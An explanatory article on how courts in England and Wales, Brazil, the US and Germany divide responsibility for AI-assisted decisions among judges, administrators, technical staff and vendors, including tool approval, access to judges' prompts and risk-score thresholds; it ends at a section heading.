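# How courts divide responsibility for AI-assisted decisions among judges, administrators and technical staff

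## How courts are run and where AI enters a decision

An AI-assisted decision is a judicial decision for which artificial intelligence (AI) software prepared some of the material the judge worked from, whether by sorting the file, transcribing the hearing, summarising the evidence, searching the law, recommending a result or drafting text. A judge signs the decision, but other people chose the software, set it up and keep it running, and some of them work for a company or a government ministry rather than for the court. How a country divides responsibility among these people depends a good deal on how it runs its courts, which most countries settled long before AI arrived.

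### The people behind a decision

The judge finds the facts, applies the law and gives judgment. In 2025 Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them Supreme Court justices, for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. One participant stated the traditional rule that "judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name". The Supreme Court's practice fits that rule, since most of the justices in the study write their own judgments. A judicial assistant may analyse cases or compile a chronology, but the justice then goes back to the cases and documents. Trial judges handle far more cases and may have less time to write, and the researchers thought help with drafting might make more sense for them.

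Clerks and other staff control what reaches the judge and in what form. Law clerks (judicial assistants, in British usage) research and sometimes draft for a particular judge, while registry staff receive documents and schedule hearings. AI can therefore enter a case through a clerk's memo even if the judge never uses it.

Court administrators run a court's budget, staff, buildings and technology. They usually decide which tools the court buys, who gets access, what training comes with them and how many cases a judge should finish in a year. The technical team, made up of the court's own specialists, configures and maintains the tools. It also controls things a judge rarely sees, such as which version of a tool is running and which legal database it searches. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation,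 warned in *Moving forward* (2023) that courts may need to pay these specialists higher salaries to use the technology effectively.

The vendor, an outside company that supplies the tool or the model inside it, controls the training data, the updates and often the information that anyone else would need to check the product. The contract is a court's main means of control over the vendor. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), another Council of Europe body, says the contract should include security audits, a ban on retraining models with court data without permission, and terms on who is liable for a data breach or system failure. CEPEJ also wants courts to be able to change supplier without losing functions, which is hard to arrange after the purchase.

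### Who runs the court

In some countries the judiciary runs its own administration. In the US federal courts, for example, the Administrative Office belongs to the judicial branch. In other countries a ministry of justice employs the staff and buys the computers. England and Wales has a mixed arrangement, in which an agency of the Ministry of Justice runs the courts under a partnership between ministers and senior judges. The judges there still write their own guidance. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers uses, governance and safeguards. The Philippine Supreme Court likewise adopted a framework from a working group chaired by one of its own senior justices, according to Manila Bulletin's *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary* (2026).

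Who runs the courts matters because governments are often parties to cases. A ministry that owns the technology may prosecute, tax or detain the people whose cases pass through it, and it can set the software's defaults without instructing any judge. The CCJE notes that the executive is responsible for technological reform of the courts in several European states. It argues that judges should take part in buying, designing and controlling technology and should agree to its introduction, especially where a ministry runs the courts alone or in partnership. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, goes further in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), recommending that judges themselves decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use. Some countries give these decisions to approval bodies.

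CEPEJ's Guidelines are less consistent on this point. One passage puts all technology and data under the judiciary's exclusive control. Another allows infrastructure that "governmental entities" control, or that a court runs jointly with a supplier. A court whose servers belong to a ministry could comply with the second passage but not the first.

Individual independence is a judge's freedom to decide a case without pressure from anyone, including other judges and administrators. AI can add to that pressure without anyone giving an order. The CCJE worries about administrators setting efficiency targets from case-management data and criticising judges who miss them. It also worries about tools that tell a judge how colleagues usually decide, because each judge who follows the trend makes it look stronger to the next. Satterthwaite reports that court AI tools in China monitor and evaluate judges'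 decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform to the output.

Institutional independence is the judiciary's freedom from government control in matters that affect judging. A tool can weaken it even when no individual judge feels any pressure, because whoever designs the tool influences every case in which it is used. The CCJE says that judges who came to depend on such tools would in effect leave decisions to the designers. It sees a similar risk in letting the executive or a national data protection regulator supervise court technology, and prefers a supervisory body inside the judiciary. A judiciary that has freed itself from the ministry may still depend on one of a few private suppliers that treat their methods as trade secrets. Institutional independence can also conflict with the independence of individual judges, as when a judicial council gains control over technology by requiring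 every judge to use the council's own tool.

### One claim from filing to judgment

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for £4,000, the unpaid part of the bill for a new roof. The homeowner replies that the roof leaks.

The builder files the claim online, and sorting software can classify it, rank its urgency and send it to a particular court or a simplified procedure. This can save a lot of time. Satterthwaite cites Brazil's VICTOR system, which does an admissibility check for the Supreme Court in a couple of seconds, while a person takes 44 minutes on average. Administrators and technical staff usually run this stage, and the judge may never see the output. Mistakes here still affect the parties, because a claim in the wrong queue waits longer and software that allocates cases also determines who will judge them. A Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about Poland's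 allocation system, whose source code is not public. The system had assigned 56 cases to one judge in a single draw, while other judges received few or none.

Speech recognition can produce the transcript of a hearing. Court staff can correct it faster than they could type it, but someone has to notice if the software omits a word that changes the meaning, such as the "didn't" in "it didn't leak before March".

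The judge, or a clerk, may then ask for a summary of the file. Satterthwaite finds the line between assisting and deciding very hard to draw in this seemingly clerical task, because a summary that plays down part of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard it. If the summary leaves out the homeowner's photographs of a wet ceiling, for example, the judge may never weigh them. CEPEJ wants the judge to verify that a summary matches the original, but Satterthwaite points out that a judge who repeats the tool's work to check it saves no time. The level of court also matters. In focus groups that Solovey and colleagues ran, judges could see AI setting out the facts on appeal, after a trial court has established them, but they would not hand over fact-finding at trial, where it may depend on who is telling the truth.

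The next step is legal research on how far a defect reduces what the customer owes. Judges have begun to do this on the spot. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes a federal magistrate judge in Florida who used an AI tool during a hearing to look up a question that had just arisen. The vendor has most control here, because it supplies both the search and the written answer. Satterthwaite cites a study in which specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters invented or misstated material between 17% and 33% of the time. The study came out in June 2025, so its figures describe products at least eighteen months old.

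A tool might also recommend a result, for example that the homeowner should pay £2,500. The CCJE imagines judges using such a prediction to test their own conclusions. Unlike a summary, a recommendation answers the question the judge has to decide. It also introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. European courts seem to have avoided this use so far. When CEPEJ surveyed its network of national contacts in October 2025, no respondent mentioned using generative AI to estimate legal outcomes in figures.

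Finally, a tool can draft the judgment. CEPEJ would allow drafts that incorporate the relevant case law only in the final phase of a gradual rollout, and only in highly standardised procedures. The proceedings it suggests for pilots include payment orders and trials over small sums. The sum in the builder's case, £4,000, might be small enough, but a dispute between two witnesses about a leak is hardly standardised. A draft can also carry forward earlier errors. If it relies on the faulty summary, it will omit the photographs too but still read well.

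### Four meanings of responsibility

If the judge relies on the summary, overlooks the photographs and awards the full £4,000, the question of who is responsible has at least four meanings.

| Meaning | Question | In the roof case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | Whose decision was it? | The judge decided the claim; court administration decided to use the summary tool |
| Duty to act | Who should have done something beforehand? | The judge should have checked the file; administrators and technical staff should have tested the tool and explained its limits |
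| Answerability | Who has to explain what happened? | The judge, through reasons that a higher court can review; administrators, for the choice and condition of the tool |
| Liability to pay | Who compensates the homeowner for a loss that an appeal does not repair? | Possibly the state, which might then claim against the vendor under the contract |

Official texts often use "responsibility" in several senses. CEPEJ gives judges "ultimate and exclusive responsibility for all judicial decisions" and, later in the same Guidelines, asks the state to take responsibility for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI. These are compatible because the judge can hold all the authority over the decision while the state pays for the damage. Brazil's National Council of Justice also leaves the final decision as the judge's responsibility, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's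 *Appendix C*, which compares national rules. That rule establishes who decides a case, but not who should test an AI summary tool.

Problems arise when duty and authority belong to different people. A judge may be required to check a tool's output without having the authority to see how the tool produced it. The administrator may have full control over the tool's settings but answer to no one for them, because a litigant can appeal against the judgment but usually not against a software configuration.

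### Use has run ahead of the rules

For some years the standard figures on AI in courts came from a survey that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, began in 2023. It drew over 500 replies, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that 44% of the judicial operators surveyed had used AI tools for work, and only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Judicial operators include prosecutors and lawyers, so the 44% is not a figure for judges alone.

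*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure of judges' AI use, though only for the United States. In December 2025 the researchers wrote to a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any tool on the list. Legal research was the most common purpose, and judges used specialised legal products more than general chatbots. Because only 22% responded, judges with strong views about AI may be over-represented, and only six appeals judges took part. The survey is still good evidence that use is no longer confined to a few enthusiasts.

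Its findings on rules and training bear more directly on the division of responsibility. About a third of judges permitted or encouraged AI use in their chambers (the judge's own office), 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Two clerks in the same courthouse may therefore work under opposite rules, each set by one judge. 45.5% of judges said court administration had not provided AI training, and 15.7% were unsure. Where administrators did offer training, three in four judges attended.

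In Europe, CEPEJ's October 2025 survey drew 33 replies from the 43 states it addressed, and 46% of respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Of those, 74% mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, which vendors design for the general public, not courts.

UNESCO published the final version of its Guidelines in 2025, with a launch planned for 4 December. They contain 15 principles and, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, separate recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges. The 2024 draft, which had 13 principles, shows how UNESCO divided responsibilities. It asked organisations to assess a tool's impact before use, obtain information from the vendor, secure the right to audit, train staff, and suspend a defective system while they investigate. It asked individuals to verify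 outputs, disclose their use of AI, avoid relying on it entirely for substantive decisions, and report apparent malfunctions.

The draft also recommended that judges whose organisation does not assess its AI systems choose tools that the provider or outside experts have tested, preferably ones with a human rights impact assessment. This shifts the organisation's job to individual judges, who may have neither the training nor the access to do it.

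## Who may approve an AI tool for court use

Approval gives a court the chance to find a tool's faults before they affect a case. If the court has assessed no tools, judges have to choose products alone, repeating work that the court could do once for everybody. Approval includes the powers to admit a tool, limit it to certain tasks or data, and withdraw it, and different bodies can hold these powers. The people who control the budget also have a lot of influence, even where they approve nothing, because a tool that nobody has paid for never comes up for approval.

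Courts put these powers in five main places, and most countries combine several of them.

| Who approves | Where it happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A central body led by a judge | England and Wales | It depends on a ministry for money and technical staff |
| A national judicial council | Brazil, for limits on commercial products and changes to risk ratings | It has to know which tools the courts are using |
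| Each court | Brazil, for tools a court builds or buys; California | A small court may not have the staff to assess a product |
| A ministry | Bavaria, for the outside providers that process court data | The government is a party to many cases |
| The individual judge | US federal courts; Brazil, where a court offers no tailored tool | Judges in one building may follow different rules |

### England and Wales

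The judiciary of England and Wales has given its judges guidance on AI since December 2023. A position statement of 9 October 2026 covers how judges get access to AI tools. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it a few weeks before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies it to tools "used by or on behalf of the judiciary", which presumably include any that staff use to generate summaries for judges.

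A central steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, oversees the development, testing and deployment of these tools. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the group assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead. Reviewing new uses is important because a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot can tidy up an email or summarise a witness statement, and a group that approved only products would have no say when judges moved from the first task to the second. People can also escalate concerns to the group, and a request to withdraw a tool would presumably begin there.

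Judges may use only approved tools for judicial purposes. An approved tool must keep its data in the UK, offer enterprise data protection (contract terms that vendors give to organisations but not to the public) and have its web access switched off. Without web access, a tool cannot send case details to an outside site as part of a search or pick up unreliable material there. It also cannot check whether a higher court has recently changed the law, unless it has its own legal database. Under these rules, the Florida magistrate judge who looked up a point of law during a hearing might have had to wait for an answer.

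These conditions protect information but do little to ensure accuracy. A product could meet all of them and still leave the homeowner's photographs out of a summary. Accuracy is a matter for the steering group and the pilots that came before it. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the tasks the pilots covered, including summarising, transcribing, redacting, building chronologies and analysing documents. The judiciary used the pilots to test how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. A busy trial judge probably most needs to know how much checking is required, because that determines whether the tool saves any time.

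The statement also limits what the group could approve. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. A tool that scored witnesses for honesty would clearly break this rule. A tool that picks out the key passages from forty witness statements is harder to classify, because choosing them is part of assessing the evidence.

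When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 what safeguards the courts had, the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the judiciary has its own procedures and policies, and that His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the ministry's agency that runs the courts, has separate principles for the systems it develops and maintains (Levitt, *Courts*, 2025). Like the judiciary, HMCTS has its own AI steering group, which has existed since June 2025 (HMCTS, *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary*, 2025). The agency uses enterprise versions of commercial products and builds other tools with its digital staff and contractors. Its planned uses include processing documents, removing names from judgments, transcription and help with judicial tasks. HMCTS has committed to testing, reviewing and monitoring every tool before and after launch (O'Reilly, *Using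 artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, 2026).

A tool for judges may therefore need approval from two steering groups, one answering to the judiciary and the other to an agency of the ministry. This double check is sensible as long as each group knows what the other has examined. HMCTS has the technical staff, so it is the natural body to test whether a transcription tool is accurate when a speaker has a Glaswegian accent or a bad microphone. Judges are better placed to know which transcription mistakes would matter. But each group may assume the other has dealt with questions that fall between their areas, such as how often a judge would notice a missing word.

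The Judicial Office supports the judiciary but is an office of the Ministry of Justice. In July 2025 it bought 300 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot for "leadership judges", the justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025) told Parliament in *Courts*. These judges include the Lady Chief Justice, the appeal judges and the judges who run individual court centres. The judges who lead the courts' work on AI therefore received one of their main AI products through an office of the ministry. Nothing suggests that ministers pressed the product on them, but the office's staff and money belong to a department whose minister sits in the cabinet.

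The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit also leads the department's adoption of AI. Its director, Dan James, is the chief AI officer and coordinates the ministry's *AI Action Plan for Justice*. The ministry calls HMCTS and the Judicial Office "key partners" and says that delivery within three years is "subject to funding", according to Law360's *UK Gov't Unveils AI Strategy To Cut Court Backlogs*. The plan promises to preserve the independence of judges. It also includes the principle "Build or buy once, use many times", meaning that the ministry prefers products that several parts of the justice system can share.

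Shared products save money, but they can reach judges after most of the choices about them have been made. Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes probation officers' conversations with offenders, is an example. By June 2026 the ministry had given it to every probation officer in England and Wales, and a similar tool was on trial in the Immigration and Asylum Tribunals, where judges would use it to transcribe case notes. An asylum hearing with an interpreter differs from a probation interview because the Home Office opposes the claim and a single mistranscribed date may damage the claimant's credibility. The judges' steering group can refuse a tool like this or ask for changes, but it needs the ministry's money to get a different one.

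### The Crown Court trials

The Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, will show how the arrangement works when there is pressure to cut delays. On 9 June 2026, four months before the position statement, the ministry announced in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that it would develop AI legal assistants for research and case analysis. David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister and Lord Chancellor, presented them as a way to cut the trial backlog. According to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), the technology was "yet to be developed". The ministry plans to build it with legal experts and AI companies and try it in "highly controlled environments" first. It will consider using the technology in court only if it meets the standard that judges and lawyers require.

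This sequence is better than putting a tool into live cases and collecting complaints, but it leaves open who decides that the standard has been met. Under the October statement, the judiciary's steering group would decide if judges are to use the assistants. Assistants for court staff would go through HMCTS, and barristers answer to their own regulators. The announcement covered "legal professionals and staff", while New Law Journal also lists judges among the users. If the prosecutor, the defence barrister and the judge all worked from the same assistant's analysis of the file, all three could miss the same omission. A body that approved the tool separately for each group of users might never consider this risk.

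Ministers and officials have also taken different positions on using AI in judicial decisions. HMCTS told lawyers' representatives in December 2025 that it was explicitly avoiding such uses. In early June 2026 O'Reilly wrote that AI may in future "assist with certain aspects of judicial decision-making", but would not replace judges in final determinations. A few days later the ministry stressed that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News. Under the judiciary's October statement, AI supports the decision but does not replace it. That wording permits an assistant that summarises the prosecution's evidence, but the ministry's permits it only if a summary that a judge relies on does not count as a role in the decision.

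A second tool in the June announcement is closer to use, and judges were already planning to adopt it. It identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a House of Lords committee that AI might later predict which cases will "crack", meaning end without a full trial, often because the defendant pleads guilty. She summarised the idea as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Law Gazette's *The lady chief justice says she expects ‘enormous opportunities’*.

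In England, listing, the job of fixing when and where a case will be heard, is formally a judicial function, although it looks like routine administration and court staff do most of it. Predicting whether a case will "crack", or end without a trial on the day the trial was due to start, partly means predicting whether the defendant will plead guilty. If the court then gives such cases less secure trial dates, a defendant who insists on a trial may wait longer because other people in similar cases pleaded guilty. The steering group would have good reason to treat that prediction as a new use that needs its own assessment, even if the listing tool already had approval.

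Lawyers broadly welcomed the plans but asked for evidence. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said the pilot "must be thoroughly evaluated". Andrew Thomas, vice-chair of the Criminal Bar Association, asked for clear guidance on safe use and pointed to the government's record on large computer projects, including the troubled rollout of the Common Platform case system. The government, however, wants to move quickly. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Sackman was arguing that the courts could not stay "stuck in the analogue age" while City law firms used the latest AI. Delay harms victims and defendants, so a steering group that refuses a useful tool also causes harm, though this is harder to see than the harm from a bad tool. The group will need the pilots' results to defend a refusal.

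### Brazil

In Brazil, individual courts approve AI tools and a national committee supervises them. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, set the rules in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*. Article 1 requires respect for each court's autonomy and lets courts develop tools that suit local conditions, provided they follow the resolution's standards for audit, monitoring and transparency.

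A court that wants to build or buy a tool first rates the tool's risk, using categories in the resolution and criteria set by the national committee. It preferably does so during testing, or at the start of internal use if the risk is low. A high-risk tool needs an impact assessment and further safeguards. The court must name people or an internal committee to check that the tool follows the rules. It may adopt only open-source or commercial products that it can adjust to local needs. It registers its tools on Sinapses, a national platform for storing, testing and auditing the judiciary's AI models.

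Under Article 10, no court may approve a tool that leaves the user no way to review or change the result. The article also bans tools that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict crime as a basis for judicial decisions, tools that rank people by social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible, and tools that recognise emotions from biometric patterns. Courts are primarily responsible for withdrawing tools as well as approving them. If a permitted tool turns out to discriminate and the court cannot remove the bias, the court must stop using it and report why.

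Above the courts sits the National Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary. Article 15 gives it 14 full members, plus alternates, and divides the seats by category:

| Members from | Vote? |
|---|---|
| The CNJ's own councillors | Yes |
| The CNJ's auxiliary judges and staff | Yes |
| The councils for the federal and labour courts | Yes |
| State, federal, labour and electoral appeal courts | Yes |
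| The national schools for judges | Yes |
| Judges chosen from names put forward by their associations | Yes |
| The Brazilian Bar Association | No |
| The public prosecution service | No |
| The public defenders | No |
| Civil society | No |

Ten of the 14 full members can vote, assuming each category other than the councillors divides its seats evenly between full members and alternates. The president of the CNJ appoints all 14. One of the two councillors chairs the committee, has the casting vote and can take urgent measures alone, subject to the full committee's confirmation. The CNJ's plenary can overturn or take over any of the committee's decisions.

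There is a reasonable argument for denying prosecutors and lawyers a vote, since they appear before the courts and might favour tools that suit their own side. But public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer and who may be the first to suffer from a bad tool. The defenders' representative may speak but, unlike the judges, cannot vote. The resolution partly compensates by letting the Bar Association, the prosecution service and other entitled bodies see a tool's impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit when there are signs that the tool violates fundamental rights.

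Article 16 mainly gives the committee powers to correct what a court has done. The committee can change the risk rating a court gave its own tool, either on the committee's initiative or at someone's request, but it must justify the change and publish a technical report. A court with a strong interest in a tool may be tempted to call it low-risk, and this power is the main safeguard against that. The committee can also order an impact assessment, and it sets audit standards and monitors the training that courts offer.

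The committee has more direct power over commercial products that judges and staff use under private licences. It can assess a product's terms on personal data and training, then ban the product, restrict it to low-risk tasks or impose conditions on data. It may do so only if the product breaks the resolution's conditions for private use or there is good reason to fear that it will, and it can reconsider if the vendor changes its terms. An English judge has to wait until a tool is approved, whereas a Brazilian judge who meets the conditions can start using a commercial product that the committee has not examined, and may have used it in many cases by the time the committee imposes a limit.

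Article 19 sets out when a judge may make that choice. Judges and staff should preferably use generative AI through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no system specifically trained and customised for the judiciary, they may take out a private subscription after completing training. They may use the product only as an aid, and the judge must check the output. The vendor may not use their data to train its models without express authorisation. Judges and staff may not enter confidential documents unless they have anonymised them at source or protected them effectively in another way. They may not use a private product for anything the resolution classes as high-risk, and they must tell their court that they are using it.

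These conditions suit a careful judge in a poor court, who would otherwise have no tool or would use one secretly. They are also demanding, because the judge has to read a vendor's data policy and decide whether it complies with the resolution. Whether a judge may keep a subscription once the court buys a tailored system is less clear. The permission depends on the court not having one, so the natural reading is that it lapses. But under the same article, judges should only "preferably" use the court's access, which suggests that they keep some choice. On the stricter reading, a court could end its judges' freedom to choose by buying a product they dislike.

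Eight months after the resolution, the committee had the power to change a tool's risk rating but was still finding out which tools existed. Its minutes of 7 November 2025, CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), record that few courts were using Sinapses and that the committee would have to rethink the platform's role as the national register of AI tools. Two days earlier, it had written to the state, federal and labour courts, giving them ten days to list their AI projects. The committee had also not yet adopted simple rules for its own decisions, and it was still waiting for a working group's guidance on prompts, the instructions that users type into generative AI.

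The Attorney General's Office had asked for government lawyers to be included in the resolution's articles on impact assessments and the committee's membership. The committee decided to collect such proposals and consider them together after the resolution had been in force for a while. It also put off a request to share the courts' tools with lawyers, because it considered this premature without a survey of the systems and a secure way to share them. It treated its proposed AI course as guidance that judicial schools could adapt. This account comes from the minutes of one meeting a year ago, and the committee may well have its register in better order by now. But the weakness is part of the design, because a supervisor that steps in after approval depends on courts to report what they have approved.

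### The United States

The US federal courts leave much more to the individual judge. In July 2025, the Administrative Office circulated interim guidance that cautioned against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and encouraged courts to adopt their own policies. Later that year, Jaitley and colleagues found that policies varied between chambers, as one would expect from this approach. Leaving the choice to judges lets them respond quickly to a good or bad product, but makes it hard for litigants to know which rule applies.

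California leaves the task to each court. Rule 10.430 of its Rules of Court, in force since September 2025, requires any court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy covers all the work of court staff, but covers judges only in tasks other than deciding cases. A separate standard gives judges non-binding advice on using AI to decide cases. A court can therefore set binding rules for a clerk's use of AI on anything, or a judge's use of it to write a speech, but not for a judge's use of it on a judgment. Most other systems leave this distinction vague. California's rules are softest for deciding cases, where a mistake would do the most harm, because judicial independence is also strongest there.

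New York, by contrast, approves AI tools centrally. Its Chief Administrative Judge, Joseph Zayas, set up the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) to study AI and develop policies on it. The state court system then adopted a policy that limits AI use to tools it has approved and requires initial and continuing training for all judges, and for all other staff with computer access, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. Zayas is a judge, but he made this policy as the head of court administration. A New York trial judge who wants to use an unapproved product is therefore in much the same position as an English judge, although no ministry is involved.

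A short approved list lets specialists test a few products properly and makes training easier, but a hidden fault in an approved tool affects every court that uses it. When each judge chooses, mistakes are more varied, and one product's failure affects fewer cases. This advantage is reduced, however, because many products run on models from the same few companies, and few judges can test a model themselves. On balance, the case for central testing seems strong. Whether a central body should also be able to compel judges is a separate question.

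### Can administrators impose, forbid or look inside a tool?

German courts have dealt with versions of this question for years. Ministries run much of the court system, and judges who think a supervisor has interfered with their independence can complain to a special service court. The German judge Berlit (2012), in *Richterliche Unabhängigkeit und elektronische Akte*, treats independence as a privilege that belongs to the judge's function within an organisation, and draws a still useful distinction between its core and its periphery. The core is deciding the case and the work that leads directly to the decision. Office routine is closer to the periphery, where administrators have more freedom to decide.

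A judgment of 13 March 2026 shows how this applies to compulsory technology. The president of Bavaria's highest administrative court had instructed judges to sign their decisions electronically once the panel had finished deliberating, and a judge challenged the order. The service court in Nuremberg rejected the challenge, in DienstG Nürnberg's *Dienstaufsicht* (2026), because the order served the orderly running of the court and did not influence the content of the decision. The court allowed a further appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

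The reasoning supports compulsory tools for filing and signing, and perhaps for transcribing if judges can check the recording. It weighs against compulsory summaries or recommendations, because a summary affects which facts the judge notices, while an electronic signature doesn't change the judgment. The judge's freedom to read the whole file is a fair defence of compulsory summaries if the judge has time to do so. That freedom has little practical value if the administrator has raised the number of cases each judge must finish because the summaries save time.

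An administrator can also impose a tool without ordering anyone to use it. A court that stops employing typists for transcripts makes its transcription software compulsory, even if its written policy calls the software optional. O'Reilly promises that AI at HMCTS will support people, not replace them, but accepts that some roles may change. Approval should therefore cover both the tool and whatever the court will withdraw when it introduces the tool.

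Forbidding a tool is easier to justify. A case file contains other people's medical records, addresses and bank details, and judicial independence does not entitle a judge to send them to a company the court has not vetted. A ban on an unsafe product also leaves the judge free to reach any decision. The objection to a ban is strongest when a ministry imposes it, because a government that is a party to the case could then deny the judge a way to check the government's own evidence. Having a judge-led body decide on bans removes most of that danger. Limiting bans to stated grounds, as Brazil's resolution does for commercial products, also helps.

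How far a judicial council may go is still open to argument, even though it is part of the judiciary. Brazil's constitution gives the CNJ control over the courts' administration and finances and over whether judges fulfil their professional duties. In a case about nepotism, the Supreme Federal Court accepted that the CNJ can issue general rules that bind the courts. But the CNJ cannot review a judgment. A rule against sending confidential files to a private vendor is well within its powers, since it concerns data and professional duty. A rule that every judge must consult a particular tool before sentencing would come much closer to directing the judgment. The resolution mostly avoids this risk by setting conditions for using AI without requiring judges to use it.

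Prompts raise a different concern because they can show a judge's doubts, discarded ideas and first impressions, much like the notes a judge makes before writing a judgment. Suppose the judge in the roof case asks an AI assistant for the strongest arguments against the homeowner, then for the strongest against the builder. Anyone who read only the first request might think the judge had already taken sides. If judges believe administrators might read their prompts, they may avoid asking awkward questions or go back to private accounts that nobody monitors.

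The leading German case on access comes from the state of Hesse, where judges objected that a central state computing office administered their network and had the technical means to access their documents. In 2010 the state's appeal court for judicial service matters allowed the arrangement only with binding rules on how administrators handled judges' documents. It also wanted the justice ministry and elected representatives of the judges to check compliance jointly. The judges wanted the arrangement stopped, but the Federal Court of Justice dismissed their further appeal in 2011. The case concerned ordinary files and drafts, but its reasoning also applies to prompts, which may reveal more of a judge's thinking than a draft.

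Bavaria has made a similar safeguard permanent. Its justice ministry has handed data processing for courts and prosecutors to a computing centre of the state tax office and to private companies. A statute therefore created an IT council to protect judicial independence and monitor the measures the ministry has agreed with the judges' representatives. *IT-Outsourcing für die Justiz*, by Süptitz and Eymann, raises the same issue about the German federal government's plan to concentrate its computing, possibly including the federal courts' systems, in a few service providers. A vendor's cloud service adds another group of administrators, who may work in another country.

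The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) tells judges in England that Copilot Chat is available on their official devices and that data they enter through their judicial accounts stays private. This protects the parties against a leak to the public, but to protect the judge, England still needs a rule on who inside the Judicial Office, HMCTS or the ministry can open the prompts, for what reason and with whose permission. Brazil also needs to add such a rule, because Resolution 615 favours access that courts monitor and requires an automatic record when generative AI helps to draft a judicial act.

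Technical staff need some access to judges' prompts, because without them they may be unable to find out why a tool leaked a file or invented a precedent. The conflict is manageable if a court separates the record that a judge used a tool from the words the judge typed. Technical staff can use the record for routine maintenance, but they should need the judge's consent or a decision by a judicial body to read the prompts. Nobody should use either to assess how a judge decides cases. In its Opinion No. 26, *Moving forward*, the CCJE already prefers a supervisory body inside the judiciary for court technology, and such a body could decide these requests. It would have to include someone who understands the logs, or it would rely on the administrators it was meant to supervise.

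## Who sets the legal rules and thresholds inside a tool

When a court approves a tool, it also accepts the legal choices built into it. Software that scores defendants awaiting trial needs an outcome to predict, a set of facts to use and a threshold for "high risk". Software that summarises a file needs instructions about what to include. Technical staff usually enter these settings, but the settings affect what a judge sees and, in some courts, what happens to a defendant unless the judge decides otherwise.

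A court may want to know which defendants are dangerous, but no database records danger, so designers predict something that databases do record, such as a new arrest. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, and some never lead to a conviction. A tool that predicts missed hearings will treat a defendant who overslept like one who fled unless its designers separate the two. Regulators can also forbid tools from predicting certain outcomes. In Brazil, the CNJ's Resolution 615 bans crime prediction, which would probably stop a judge from relying on a score for the risk of a new arrest, though perhaps not on one for the risk of a missed hearing.

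The choice of which facts a tool uses raises questions of equal treatment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment, notes that these tools leave out race but typically include age, and that Black defendants in the US tend to be younger than white defendants. Leaving out gender can also be unfair, because the tool may then overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

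### Where "high risk" begins

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants and gives 500 of them a 10% chance of missing court, 300 a 25% chance and 200 a 45% chance. If these estimates are right, 215 people will miss court: 50 from the first group, 75 from the second and 90 from the third. The court still has to decide which defendants to flag as high risk.

| | 40% cut-off | 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
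| Defendants flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged, but would have appeared | 110 | 335 |
| Flagged, and would have missed court | 90 | 165 |
| Not flagged, and will miss court | 125 | 50 |

The lower cut-off flags 75 more people who would miss court, but also 225 more who would have appeared, or three unnecessary flags for each extra missed hearing it catches. This ratio comes from the data, but deciding whether to accept it requires a judgment about how bad a missed hearing is compared with an unnecessary flag. A court that considers a missed hearing five times as bad should prefer the 20% cut-off, while one that considers it twice as bad should prefer 40%.

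Accuracy alone can't determine which cut-off to use. The 40% cut-off classifies 765 defendants correctly and the 20% cut-off classifies 615, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 785 correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against relying on accuracy for this reason, and they regard the choice of threshold as normative, not empirical. They also ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others.

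The right cut-off for flagging defendants depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a text message reminding them of their court date, flagging 335 people who would have come to court anyway does little harm. If it leads to detention, those 335 people may lose their jobs or homes. Yet the people who set the cut-off are often not the ones who decide the consequence.

### How the PSA turns scores into recommendations

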